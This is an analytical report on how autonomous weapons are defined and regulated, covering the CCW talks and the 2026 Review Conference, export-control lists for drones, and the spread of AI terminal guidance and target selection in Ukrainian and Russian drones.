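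The Harpy attacks equipment, but it probably counts as lethal under the capability test in the UN entry because its warhead can kill the people operating a radar. The entry's exclusion might apply if a crew had located a particular radar and launched a Harpy to destroy it at a set time. It would not apply to the Harpy's usual task, which is to attack any matching radar that switches on while the weapon is overhead.

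### The case for a high threshold, and the reply

Most weapons now in service are closer to the Harpy than to the weapons described in the British and Chinese definitions. They match sensor readings to stored patterns, and they do not understand orders, rewrite their missions or acquire new functions in the field. States could sign a treaty limited to weapons with those abilities without changing anything in their arsenals, because it would not cover ships' defensive guns, loitering munitions that hunt radars, or drones that use image recognition to find tanks.

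Governments that prefer a high threshold have a serious argument. For decades, most navies have relied on guns that select and engage incoming missiles by themselves, because the missiles arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. If "autonomous weapon" includes these guns, a ban on autonomous weapons could prohibit equipment that protects crews and has a long record of use. The CCW group's mandate was also to address "emerging technologies", which would exclude a 30-year-old munition. Rivals may be able to agree only on a narrow class, and an agreed ban on a few terrible weapons could be worth more than a broad one that the main military powers ignore.

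Some states go further and question whether weapons of any kind need new limits. Russia told the preparatory meeting for the Review Conference in September 2026 that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm, according to the meeting's transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The United States made a similar claim about civilian risk in a paper of 4 November, according to 日本時事新聞. Neither argument depends on a narrow definition, since a state can accept a broad one and still oppose binding rules for the weapons it covers.

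Critics of the high threshold start from the harm that people fear, which is that a commander who releases a radar-hunting munition does not know exactly what it will hit or when. This uncertainty comes from handing over the choice of target, and it is no smaller when the machine is crude. A crude machine may be worse, because it cannot detect that the enemy has put a radar on a hospital roof. A threshold based on intelligence would exempt that machine while regulating a more capable one that might detect the hospital.

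Nobody has a good test for the high threshold either. An inspector can establish in a trial whether a drone attacks an object without a person's approval, but it is much harder to tell whether the drone "understood" an intention or only followed complicated rules. The British note of 2011 made this harder still by classing any logical rule-following as automation. All software follows rules at some level, so a government could describe its weapons as automated indefinitely.

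A broad definition of autonomous weapons need not lead to a broad ban. The Pentagon classes defensive guns as autonomous but exempts most of them from senior review. The ICRC's proposal also defines the class broadly, but would prohibit only two parts of it and attach conditions to the rest. This approach addresses most of the practical worry about defensive guns, but not all of it. Campaigners, banks and parliaments may still be suspicious of any weapon labelled "autonomous", whatever the detailed rules allow, and exemptions that diplomats promise at the start of a negotiation can disappear before the end.

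On balance, the broad definition is better for deciding which weapons need rules. The high threshold is legitimate for describing weapons that nobody should build, which is how France uses it. It is misleading when a government uses it to define all autonomous weapons and then reports that it has none.

### The dispute over meaningful human control

States have been unable to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons, so they have tried to agree on what people must do when using them. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. This avoided the argument over thresholds of autonomy, because the use of any weapon, however sophisticated, would be acceptable only if a person had real control over the attack.

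"Meaningful human control" has no agreed definition. Most proponents take it to mean that a person knows what the weapon will attack and in what surroundings, has time to think, and can limit or stop the attack. They insist on "meaningful" because even a person who presses a button whenever a light comes on has some control. Opponents answer that nobody can say in advance how much control is enough, and that "control" suggests a person must direct the weapon throughout its flight, which would rule out many ordinary homing missiles. The United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment" because a commander can exercise judgment before the launch and need not control the weapon afterwards.

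The CCW drafters combined the two vocabularies. The December 2025 text called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and listed what states should do to ensure it:

- keep the weapons under a responsible chain of command, with a person assessing the legal obligations
- limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements
- prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time learning
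- make sure that people can deactivate it in time, or that it can disable or destroy itself
- confine it to a defined perimeter and to military objects

None of these measures requires a person to approve each strike. A Harpy could meet most of them if its crew restricted it to a stretch of sea, set a time limit and fitted a self-destruct mechanism. The difference between "judgment" and "control" is therefore smaller than the long dispute over the words suggests. Whether such limits are compulsory matters more. The draft introduced its list with "should", which in diplomatic texts means a recommendation.

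The wording weakened over the summer. Delegates discussing the September text referred to "control and human judgment". UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, listed a side event that week with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. Türkiye, which produces the Kargu-2 drone, stated for the record that the references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control at every phase of a weapon's use. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form it takes. Austria, by contrast, warned that differing national interpretations could undermine the law.

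Under the Russian approach, a state could satisfy the requirement with its existing procedures. The requirement would still have some value because other governments could ask about those procedures. But two armies could use identical drones in identical ways and still report differently on whether their soldiers exercised control.

### What the Review Conference and the General Assembly decided

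In September many states regarded the experts' report as thin but usable. Austria regretted that a few delegations had caused last-minute deletions and fundamental changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) said the report understated the progress states had made but gave them enough of a basis to negotiate a treaty. The ICRC complained that the experts had merely restated general principles and dropped a widely supported ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. The December draft had included a version of that ban, covering weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires.

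The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 to decide what should come next. The parties arrived with very different plans, which 日本時事新聞 compared:

| Plan | What the experts would produce | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
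| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Decision | An instrument whose legal status remains open | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that the plan for a protocol by 2028 had clear majority support early in the week. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. But Russia had blocked the agenda on the first day, and on the final night the majority gave up one term after another, including "protocol", which became "instrument". At about two in the morning on Saturday 21 November, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the text no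 longer mentioned prohibitions.

The experts have until 2028 to write an instrument that explains how the law of armed conflict applies to these weapons. They will also recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. They work by consensus, so any state that opposes a protocol can block the recommendation. The conference endorsed the September report, including paragraph 25. That paragraph allows later changes, so the argument over the word "identify" and over capability can resume when the group meets on 1 March 2027.

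Reactions split along the same lines as before. The Swiss presidency called the outcome a "significant step forward", according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate and repeated its call for "meaningful human control". The Swiss view has some merit, because the previous mandate was only to collect elements of an instrument and the new one is to draft it.

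The General Assembly votes by majority, so a few states cannot block a resolution. On 29 October its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to approve a draft resolution urging the CCW's parties to move on to negotiating an instrument. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. The committee's drafts normally go to the full Assembly in December. Such resolutions are not binding, and the Review Conference declined to move on to negotiations.

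Løvold concluded that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them outside the CCW. One precedent is the Arms Trade Treaty, which the General Assembly adopted by vote in 2013 after consensus talks had failed. A treaty made that way could use a broad definition and firm prohibitions, but the states that make or use many of the weapons would probably not join. A CCW protocol would also bind only the states that accept it. The protocol on blinding laser weapons, adopted in 1995 before any army had used them, had 111 parties in May 2026.

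## Export controls: range, payload and the occasional autonomy criterion

Export controls apply when a company wants to sell a machine or its software abroad, while the United Nations talks concern how armed forces may use autonomous weapons. The controls mostly ignore autonomy because the officials who wrote them were more worried about how far a drone can fly and how much it can carry.

### How a control list works

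A control list sets out goods, software and technology that companies may need a licence to export. Each entry has a code and a technical description. Exporters look for an entry that fits their product and check what it requires. Under the US Commerce Department's rules, whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the reason for the control, the destination, the buyer and the intended use. A company may therefore be free to ship a drone to Canada but need a licence to send the same model to China.

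The United States has two main export control lists. The State Department runs the US Munitions List, which covers weapons as well as items that give a critical military or intelligence advantage. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the Commerce Control List. It includes some less sensitive military items and many "dual-use" goods, which have both civil and military uses.

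Many of the entries in export control lists come from informal groups of governments. The Missile Technology Control Regime dates from 1987 and has 35 members, and the Wassenaar Arrangement deals with conventional arms and dual-use goods. Neither is a treaty, so members have to copy the agreed entries into their own law. The European Commission's *EU list of dual use items* (2025) does this for the European Union.

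### The missile regime's thresholds

The main drone entry in the Missile Technology Control Regime's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) covers uncrewed aircraft that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. These aircraft belong to Category I, the most sensitive class, and members review exports of them with a "strong presumption of denial", in the words of Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*. Category II includes all other uncrewed aircraft with that range, however little they can carry. According to *Other Rocket and UAV Systems*, a chapter of an older handbook from the regime, they are included because chemical and biological weapons can weigh much less than nuclear ones.

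The Category I entry covers cruise missiles, target drones and reconnaissance drones alike, even though a cruise missile steers itself and a reconnaissance drone may have a pilot at the controls for its whole flight.

The way members calculate range also removes most of the difference between remotely piloted and autonomous aircraft. They take the greatest one-way distance the aircraft could fly with full tanks, at its most efficient speed and height and with no wind, and disregard any limit from its data link. If a drone's radio reaches 150 kilometres but it has fuel for 400, its range counts as 400 kilometres. This is sensible, because a buyer could later fit a satellite link or program the drone to fly by itself.

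The regime also gives little weight to what the manufacturer intends. Officials have to consider whether a buyer could extend an aircraft's range by carrying less payload and more fuel, and the handbook warns that what an aircraft can do may differ from the maker's specifications or the planned use. Under Directive 3000.09, by contrast, a drone that could attack by itself does not need senior review if nobody intends to use it that way.

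Autonomy appears in one Category II entry, for drones that can spray more than 20 litres of aerosol. To fall under it, a drone must have either "an autonomous flight control and navigation capability" or the ability to fly under a human operator's control beyond direct vision. Because either capability is enough, an exporter does not have to decide whether a crop sprayer is autonomous or remotely operated. The entry excludes sprayers that an operator must keep in sight to fly.

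### The US reinterpretation

The missile regime does distinguish aircraft by whether a pilot is on board, which is the simplest form of the location test. A fighter jet can carry far more than 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, but the drone entry does not cover it because it has a crew.

The United States has gradually weakened the effect of that distinction. In 2020 it decided to treat selected Category I drones with a top speed below 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This removed the presumption of denial for aircraft such as the Reaper, which is slow but has a long range. The Biden administration kept the policy, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes*.

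On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced it would review drone exports case by case, much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft. Reuters (2025) reported that the change opened the way for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 MQ-9 drones. The State Department maintained that its reviews would still prevent the spread of weapons of mass destruction and the means to deliver them, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales*.

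The United States made both changes alone, and the annex's thresholds remain the same. Neither change depended on autonomy. The first used speed, which distinguishes a Reaper from a cruise missile fairly well. The second gave less weight to the pilot being on the ground, but it applies equally to a drone that needs no pilot.

### The Wassenaar drone entry

Wassenaar's entry for civilian drones, 9A012, once resembled the missile regime's entry for sprayers in that either of two features was enough. In the early 2010s it covered drones that had autonomous flight control and navigation, such as an autopilot with an inertial navigation system, and drones that a human operator could control beyond direct vision, for example by watching a television picture.

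By the middle of the decade Wassenaar's members had replaced both with a test based on sight and endurance. They negotiate in private and seldom explain their decisions, but the spread of cheap autopilots is a likely reason for the change. Once hobbyists could buy drones that held their position and flew home by themselves, "autonomous flight control" no longer distinguished sensitive aircraft from consumer drones.

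The US list kept the newer wording until August 2026. As the Federal Register (2026) printed it in January, the entry covered drones that could fly for at least an hour and were designed for controlled flight beyond the operator's "natural vision", meaning unaided sight, with or without glasses. A flight time of half an hour was enough if the drone was also designed to take off and fly steadily in gusts of 46.3 kilometres an hour.

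The entry defines an operator as a person who "initiates or commands" the flight. Somebody who steers a drone through a video link commands its flight, and somebody who presses a button and lets it follow a stored route initiates it. The entry therefore covers both drones, as long as they are designed to fly out of the operator's sight. Directive 3000.09 categorizes systems by the operator's part in choosing targets, but the Wassenaar entry uses the operator mainly as the point from which to judge whether the drone is out of sight.

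The United States then revised its own version through BIS's *Streamlining Export Controls for Drone Exports* (2026), which took effect on 13 August. The rule dropped the wind test and raised the endurance threshold for national security controls to three hours. Drones below that threshold now face only anti-terrorism controls, so companies can send them to most countries without a licence. Stricter controls still apply to those with a range of at least 300 kilometres or with certain advanced cameras, lasers, radars or navigation sensors.

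The new rule also tightened some controls. The law firm WSGR points out that it added some drones with very short endurance to the entry because they can fly beyond the operator's sight. Their makers must now check more carefully for military buyers in China, Venezuela and a few other countries. Whether an ordinary civilian drone is in the entry therefore depends on whether it can fly beyond the operator's sight, and its endurance affects how strict the controls are.

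### Where autonomy does decide

Autonomy matters more underwater, because radio signals fade quickly in seawater. A submersible without a cable must either receive its orders by sound or light, which limits how much information it gets, or navigate on its own. Wassenaar's entry 8A001 covers uncrewed submersibles designed to decide a course relative to a geographical reference "without real-time human assistance". It also covers submersibles with an acoustic command link, even if they are not autonomous.

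In 2025 the United States added a stricter autonomy test to the Munitions List. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2025), a rule in force since 15 September of that year, covers uncrewed, untethered underwater vessels only if they weigh more than 3,000 pounds (about 1,360 kilograms) and are designed to run "without human interaction" for more than 24 hours or more than 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres).

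The State Department considered 3,000 pounds the smallest size at which a buyer could turn such a vessel into a significant weapon, for instance with torpedoes or naval mines. It chose 24 hours because the information behind a military order stays useful for roughly that long, and 70 nautical miles because a vessel travels that far in a day at about three knots. It also argued that a machine that runs alone for a day must be able to notice changes in its surroundings, its mission and its own condition, and adapt to them. That is doubtful as a general rule, since quite simple software could keep a vessel on a preset course through open water for a day.

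Unlike most definitions of autonomy, this test can be checked by measuring time and distance. But a manufacturer could design around it. A heavy vessel that stops every 20 hours for fresh instructions would fall outside the entry at three knots, because it covers 60 nautical miles between stops, but inside it at four knots, when it covers 80. The rule also does not define "human interaction", so it is unclear whether a person who merely receives a status report has interacted with the vessel. The sensible reading is that they have not, because receiving a report gives them no part in what the vessel does next.

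Companies objected that the test would catch civilian machines, including some of the HUGIN vessels that oceanographers and the oil industry use. The State Department kept the entry but created a licence exemption for temporary exports of vessels up to 8,000 pounds for specified civil purposes, provided no foreign person takes over ownership, registration or control. The department also noted that most of the survey vessels one commenter described were designed for remote operation and so fell outside the entry. In this case the difference between remote operation and autonomy does decide whether a company needs a State Department licence.

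Category VIII of the Munitions List also has two entries for aircraft parts that depend on what software can do. One covers flight-control systems for drones with "swarming capability", meaning that the drones interact to stay together and avoid collisions, or to coordinate their targeting if they are armed. The other covers "threat-adaptive autonomous flight control systems", a term that the State Department's *Amendment to the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* clarified in 2016. Such a system changes an aircraft's flight in response to an enemy threat without input from the pilot.

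Neither entry depends on who selects the target. A swarm may meet the first description even if a person must approve every strike, while a single drone that finds and attacks tanks on its own does not meet it. The threat-adaptive system could be on an aircraft with a pilot on board.

The State Department has ruled out autonomy as a criterion for ground vehicles. A note in force since September 2025 clarifies that the Munitions List's category for ground vehicles covers any vehicle that meets the technical description, such as an armoured vehicle with a gun, whether its control is "manual, remote, or autonomous". In an earlier version of the rule, the State Department (2025) called the type of control "irrelevant", even for machines that the public might call robots.

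These entries may change again. The State Department later proposed revising the Munitions List and its definitions, according to PRIA's US regulation-tracking page *State Department Rewrites Munitions List, Including Underwater Drone Rules*.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds to a foreign sale

The Pentagon's weapons directive contains no special export test for autonomous weapons. Their foreign sales go through the same security and disclosure procedures as sales of semi-autonomous weapons. The Under Secretary for Policy approves the Department of Defense's position on a sale, but the State Department licenses commercial weapons sales.

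The same Under Secretary takes part in the senior review of autonomous weapons, so the person who approves the Pentagon's position may already know the weapon well. But that review is for the US military's own weapons, so the directive would not clearly require one for an autonomous munition that a company developed with its own money and only for a foreign customer. Officials could still refuse the sale under export law and general policy on arms transfers.

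### One drone before and after an update

Suppose an American company makes a small unarmed drone with an ordinary camera. It can stay up for 90 minutes and travel 90 kilometres, and a distant operator steers it by video throughout the flight. The company sells ten to a surveying firm in Brazil. A year later, the company releases an update that recognises tanks and marks them on the operator's screen.

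Before August 2026, the original sale would normally have needed a licence because the drone could fly for more than an hour. Such a sale now needs no licence for most destinations, including Brazil. Global Sanctions' *BIS eases US export controls on drones* (2026) reports that the new rule also eased controls on related software. If the update only improved the video link, the company could send it to Brazil without a licence.

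A drone with target recognition may fall under 9A610, a stricter BIS entry for military aircraft that are not on the Munitions List. The August rule clarified that this entry includes drones "specially designed" for military use. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, the key question is whether a drone meets that description, not just how it performs. If a company modifies a drone for a military customer by adding even one minor feature that a civil version would not have, it should review the drone under 9A610. The drone may still avoid the stricter classification, because the legal definition of "specially designed" has exceptions.

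The results for the drone are as follows:

| Entry | What it depends on | First sale | After the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile regime, Categories I and II | Range and payload, or spraying equipment | Not covered | No change |
| 9A012, civilian drones | Flight beyond sight, endurance, range and certain sensors | Covered, with light controls | No change, unless the drone becomes a military one |
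| 9A610, military aircraft | Special design for military use | Not covered | Needs review if the feature is for a military customer |
| Munitions List, swarming | Coordination between drones | Not covered | No change |

The surveying firm has no obvious use for software that recognises tanks, so the company would struggle to explain the update as a civil product. If the software instead recognises "large vehicles" and the company sells it for counting lorries on building sites, the feature has a civil purpose and the drone probably stays under 9A012, even though a soldier could use it to look for tanks. The classification therefore depends heavily on whom the company wrote the software for and how it describes the feature.

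The entries also do not depend on how much of the decision the update gives to the drone. A version that points out tanks to the operator and a version that follows a tank by itself once the link fails would both raise the question of military design. An armed drone would already be covered by the Munitions List, and an update that let it attack without approval would not move it to a different aircraft entry. The same update could, however, make it an autonomous weapon under Directive 3000.09 and lead to senior review.

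The missile regime's software rules would apply to a larger drone with a range of 400 kilometres. Permission to export an aircraft also covers the minimum software needed to run it, and bug fixes that do not otherwise enhance its "capability and/or performance". An update that adds target recognition enhances what the drone can do, so the original permission would not cover it. The update would need a new licence only if it also matched a software entry. One such entry covers software that coordinates more than one of the aircraft's subsystems. It would probably not apply to a program that only labels pictures, but it might apply to one that used the pictures to steer the aircraft.

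### Why list-makers prefer things they can measure

Range, payload and endurance are practical criteria for a system that relies on thousands of companies to classify their own products, because an engineer can calculate them and an official in another country can repeat the calculation. The result does not depend on the manufacturer's intentions or the mode the operator has selected. It is also fairly hard to change after the sale, because a software update cannot enable a drone to carry 500 kilograms if it is too small to do so.

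Lists of named products would be even easier to apply, but the State Department explained in its 2025 rule that a company could evade them by renaming or slightly modifying an item. Defining controlled items by their performance avoids this problem. An autonomy criterion would bring some of it back, because a company could ship a drone with its autonomous mode disabled and send the code to unlock it later.

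The range and payload thresholds work well for the missile regime's original purpose, because a nuclear attack would do the same damage whether a pilot or a computer steered the aircraft. They work less well for small drones. A munition that flies for 40 minutes and chooses its own targets falls below both thresholds. It would still be on the Munitions List as a weapon, but a civilian drone of the same size, with much the same camera and software, might need no licence.

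Hardware controls can limit autonomy indirectly. BIS kept strict controls on drones with certain thermal cameras and precise gyroscopes, partly because a buyer could remove the parts and use them elsewhere. The law firm Steptoe quotes the rule, in which BIS raised concerns about cheap drones with "easily-removable payloads". A drone without good sensors is worse at finding targets and at navigating when an enemy jams satellite signals. But better software can compensate for an ordinary camera, at least in daylight, which weakens this kind of control.

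Physical thresholds also become outdated, though usually more slowly. According to DLA Piper (2026), the old 30-minute limit was no longer effective because the know-how to exceed it was widespread. International lists take longer to change than national ones. The European Commission (2025) blamed Russia's behaviour for difficulties in agreeing on new controls, and the EU added some items to its own list without waiting for full agreement.

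Control lists are harder to apply to public software. The missile regime does not control software that is "in the public domain", which anyone may pass on without restriction, and it exempts much mass-market software too. The surveying firm in Brazil could therefore download a free image-recognition program, train it on photographs of tanks and install it on the drones it already owns, without anyone exporting a listed item. The firm would have made the most important change itself, after the sale, to drones that matched their paperwork when they left the United States.

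Governments try to cover such cases with controls on the buyer and the intended use. Under the August rule, civilian drones and their software also need a licence when the buyer is a military user in certain countries, even if the drone's performance would not require one. These controls can stop a sale to a known army or arms factory, but they are much weaker against a buyer who hides the purpose or only later decides to turn a survey drone into a weapon.

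## How remotely piloted drones gained autonomous functions

Ukrainians now routinely equip ordinary drones to recognise and follow targets. Local companies sell the camera, computer and software as a small kit that fits many makes of drone. Soldiers want the kits mainly because jamming keeps cutting the radio link between pilot and drone, and the drone then has to finish the mission without its pilot.

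Most of these aircraft are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters whose pilots steer by live video from an onboard camera. An FPV attack drone carries explosives and destroys itself on impact. Unless the drone has extra software, the pilot controls its height, speed and direction by hand until it hits.

### How pilots lose contact

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes two kinds of Russian jamming. It draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and manufacturers. Portable jammers block signals within 200 to 300 metres of valuable equipment, so the pilot loses the link to the drone on its final approach. Larger transmitters disrupt radio over much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers often interfere with Ukrainian drones too.

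Links also fail without jamming, because hills and buildings block radio signals. Even a working link may have a delay of two to three seconds. A lorry at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so the pilot is aiming at a place the lorry has already left.

Jakub Jajcay, a Slovak volunteer, served with a Ukrainian FPV drone team for six months from late 2024 and became disillusioned with the drones, partly because they were so easy to jam. In *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, Axe (2026) argues that Jajcay was right at the time but that terminal guidance has since largely solved the jamming problem.

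### How terminal guidance works

VGI-9 is one of the most widely used Ukrainian targeting systems, according to manufacturers who spoke to CSIS. Someone must enter a PIN before each mission, so that an enemy who captures the drone cannot use its targeting functions. The pilot then flies towards the target area while the screen shows how badly jamming is affecting the signal. If the link is about to fail, the pilot can switch on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed zone.

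Once the link is back, the pilot looks for a target, confirms it by eye and activates the lock. The drone then steers itself onto the chosen point without further input. If the link holds, the pilot can still make small corrections, for example to hit a tank where its armour is thinnest.

A similar module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $50 to $100. In a demonstration for CSIS, the pilot found a moving lorry on the screen and flipped a switch, and a red square appeared around the lorry. One algorithm then followed the lorry from frame to frame while another flew the drone. A neural network, a kind of software that learns patterns from examples, kept correcting the lorry's outline as it moved.

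A drone has to lock onto its target from outside a jammer's range. A Ukrainian system called TFL-1 steers the drone for the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan's *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*, which cites Le Monde. That is enough to cross the 200 to 300 metres that a portable jammer protects.

Under the US test, a drone that works this way is semi-autonomous, because the pilot selects the target before the software takes over. Intercepted footage in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* appears to show this sequence. The drone loses its signal several times, and its display then shows that it is awaiting target confirmation. It locks on about six seconds later. Waiting for confirmation also meets the Pentagon's 2012 lost-link rule, provided that the confirmation came from a person.

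### Hit rates and numbers in service

The most widely quoted figures for the effect of terminal guidance come from CSIS interviewees describing the situation around the end of 2024. They estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent, so units could expect to use one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

CSIS calls this a three- to fourfold improvement, although its own ranges imply anywhere from three and a half to eight times. The gain would be less than threefold for highly skilled pilots, who already hit their targets 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

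These figures are estimates by soldiers and companies, some of which sell the systems, rather than results from a controlled trial. A large improvement is likely because people from several organisations agreed on the estimates, but that agreement doesn't make the exact percentages reliable. A hit means only that the drone struck within a "reasonable" distance of its aiming point, and it may disable a tank without destroying it.

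The number of drones with terminal guidance is harder to establish. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, equal to about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones of all kinds it built that year. The share has certainly risen since. According to Axe, short-range FPV drones began to receive AI targeting on a large scale in 2025, followed in 2026 by fixed-wing drones that attack supply routes up to about 240 kilometres behind the front.

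A more recent count of guided drones does not seem to be public. In *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, Thomas (2026) reported in September that former Ukrainian defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov put drones' share of battlefield strikes at 95 per cent, but that figure includes drones that a pilot steers all the way.

### From marking a target to searching an area

Some kits also find the target. A module from the company ZIR, about the size of a bar of soap, detects objects and locks on to them from a kilometre away. Its software can identify tanks, artillery, infantry and civilian cars. The drone remains semi-autonomous if the software only points out these objects and the pilot decides which to attack.

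ZIR is also working towards drones that find and attack targets by themselves. According to CSIS, its system can use a free autopilot program to carry out missions without communications, and an operator can upload a mission to find and destroy targets within a specified zone. A drone on such a mission would be autonomous under the US test because the operator would have chosen a zone, not a target. It could have the same airframe, camera and computer as on a flight where the pilot marked a tank by hand.

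The Fourth Law plans to reach full autonomy in stages. The stage after terminal guidance is automatic bombing, in which the drone drops its weapon and the pilot flies it home. The company was also testing software that finds targets by itself, and had it running on very cheap hardware. With all these functions, a pilot would only have to launch the drone and mark a point on a map. The pilot has selected the target if that point is a parked howitzer that scouts have located, but the software will have to select one if the point is a crossroads where military lorries often pass.

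Around the end of 2024, the Lyutyi, a long-range drone that Ukraine uses against Russian oil refineries, could fly parts of its route alone but relied mainly on a person for the final approach. One operator described a target more than 1,250 kilometres away and mission plans of 15 to 20 pages. By June 2026, a Ukrainian ministry was describing drones whose onboard systems take over navigation and targeting once they reach a designated grid square, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026).

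The word "targeting" could mean that the drone recognises a particular storage tank its planners chose weeks earlier, which would make it semi-autonomous, or that it attacks whatever suitable object it finds in the square, which would make it autonomous. A refinery attack with a detailed plan is more likely to be semi-autonomous. Vehicles move, so nobody could plan an attack on them in the same way.

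### Kargu-2 in Libya

The best-known disputed cases involve five weapons. For most of them the US classification depends on a fact that outsiders do not have:

| Weapon | Likely class under the US test | Fact that would change or settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, as used in Libya | Unknown | Whether an operator marked each target before the drone flew on alone |
| V2U | Autonomous, if Ukrainian intelligence is right | Whether Russian crews choose a particular target before launch |
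| Drones in Operation Spiderweb | Semi-autonomous | Whether operators chose particular groups of aircraft or only airfields to search |
| Switchblade 600, earlier versions | Semi-autonomous | Whether it could choose a new target after losing the first |
| Altius 600 and 700 | Semi-autonomous as reportedly used | Whether users have authorised a mode that attacks without approval |

The claim about the Kargu-2 rests on one paragraph that a United Nations panel of experts published in March 2021. ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces it. The panel wrote that unmanned combat aircraft "or" lethal autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2, along with other loitering munitions, attacked supply convoys and retreating fighters loyal to the Libyan commander Khalifa Haftar. That wording does not establish that a Kargu-2 carried out any particular attack.

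The panel added that the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, which it called "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". It was describing the weapons' programming, not an attack that a witness saw. *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis from the Lieber Institute, pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that the weapons had killed anyone.

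STM, the Turkish manufacturer of the Kargu-2, denied that the drone could strike autonomously, Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM says a human operator carries out the entire precision strike. However, KPBS (2021) said people can operate the drone either autonomously or manually.

The panel's most quoted phrase does not establish whether the drone was autonomous, because a drone with terminal guidance can also attack without a data link. If the operator marked a lorry and the drone then lost contact, it was semi-autonomous. The word "find" suggests that the drone searched for the lorry on its own, which would make it autonomous, but the panel's paragraph gives no evidence of what happened in any single flight.

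### Russia's V2U

The V2U is the strongest of the five candidates for a fully autonomous weapon. Ukrainian military intelligence first noticed this Russian loitering munition at a public event in Kazan in September 2024, and Just Security dates its deployment to February 2025. The agency published details of the drone's components on 9 June 2025. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quotes the agency as saying that the V2U can "autonomously search for and select targets" and reports that Russian forces were using it on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine.

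Almost all the evidence about Russia's V2U drone comes from Ukraine, which has an interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) therefore treated the Ukrainian intelligence account as unconfirmed. Calibre Defence's *Russia’s V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* was also cautious, explaining that the drone's camera and computer could find Ukrainian forces if the Russians had trained the software well enough, but might only help it navigate by comparing the ground with stored pictures.

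A later CSIS study, *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, makes a stronger case that Russia's V2U drone is autonomous. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. CSIS also reports that in battle the drones selected targets independently and flew in coordinated groups that used visual markings. The study concludes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties.

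If the technicians are right about the missing parts, nobody could have approved a V2U's attack during the flight. Somebody could still have chosen the target beforehand, as with a cruise missile. A V2U that carried a picture of one particular depot and attacked only that depot would be semi-autonomous. Choosing targets beforehand could explain attacks on buildings, but not on moving vehicles that nobody had seen before launch, so the reports of independent target selection are stronger evidence of autonomy than the missing radio. Outsiders would need to see the mission file, or a well-documented series of attacks on such vehicles, to be sure whether the V2U selects its own targets.

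Ukraine has made a similar claim about the MS001, a variant of the long-range Shahed drone that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities. Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* reports that Major General Vladyslav Klochkov said the drone can identify targets without coordinates and strike without outside commands. Like the V2U, it carries an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer. That computer can run navigation software as well as targeting software, so its presence shows only that the drone might be able to choose targets.

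### Spiderweb, Switchblade and Altius

According to Just Security, the drones in Operation Spiderweb, often described as an autonomous attack, were probably semi-autonomous because operators had selected the target groups. Parked aircraft are also an easier case than a formation of tanks because they are unlikely to scatter before a small drone arrives. The drones would instead count as autonomous if operators had marked only an airfield and left the software to look for bombers. That remains possible, since "target groups" could mean a particular row of aircraft or every aircraft of one type.

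The earlier Switchblade 600 fits the semi-autonomous category well, since its operator gave up control only for the dive onto a selected target. It would have been autonomous if it had included a mode designed to look for another target after losing the first. Later versions may not have these limits.

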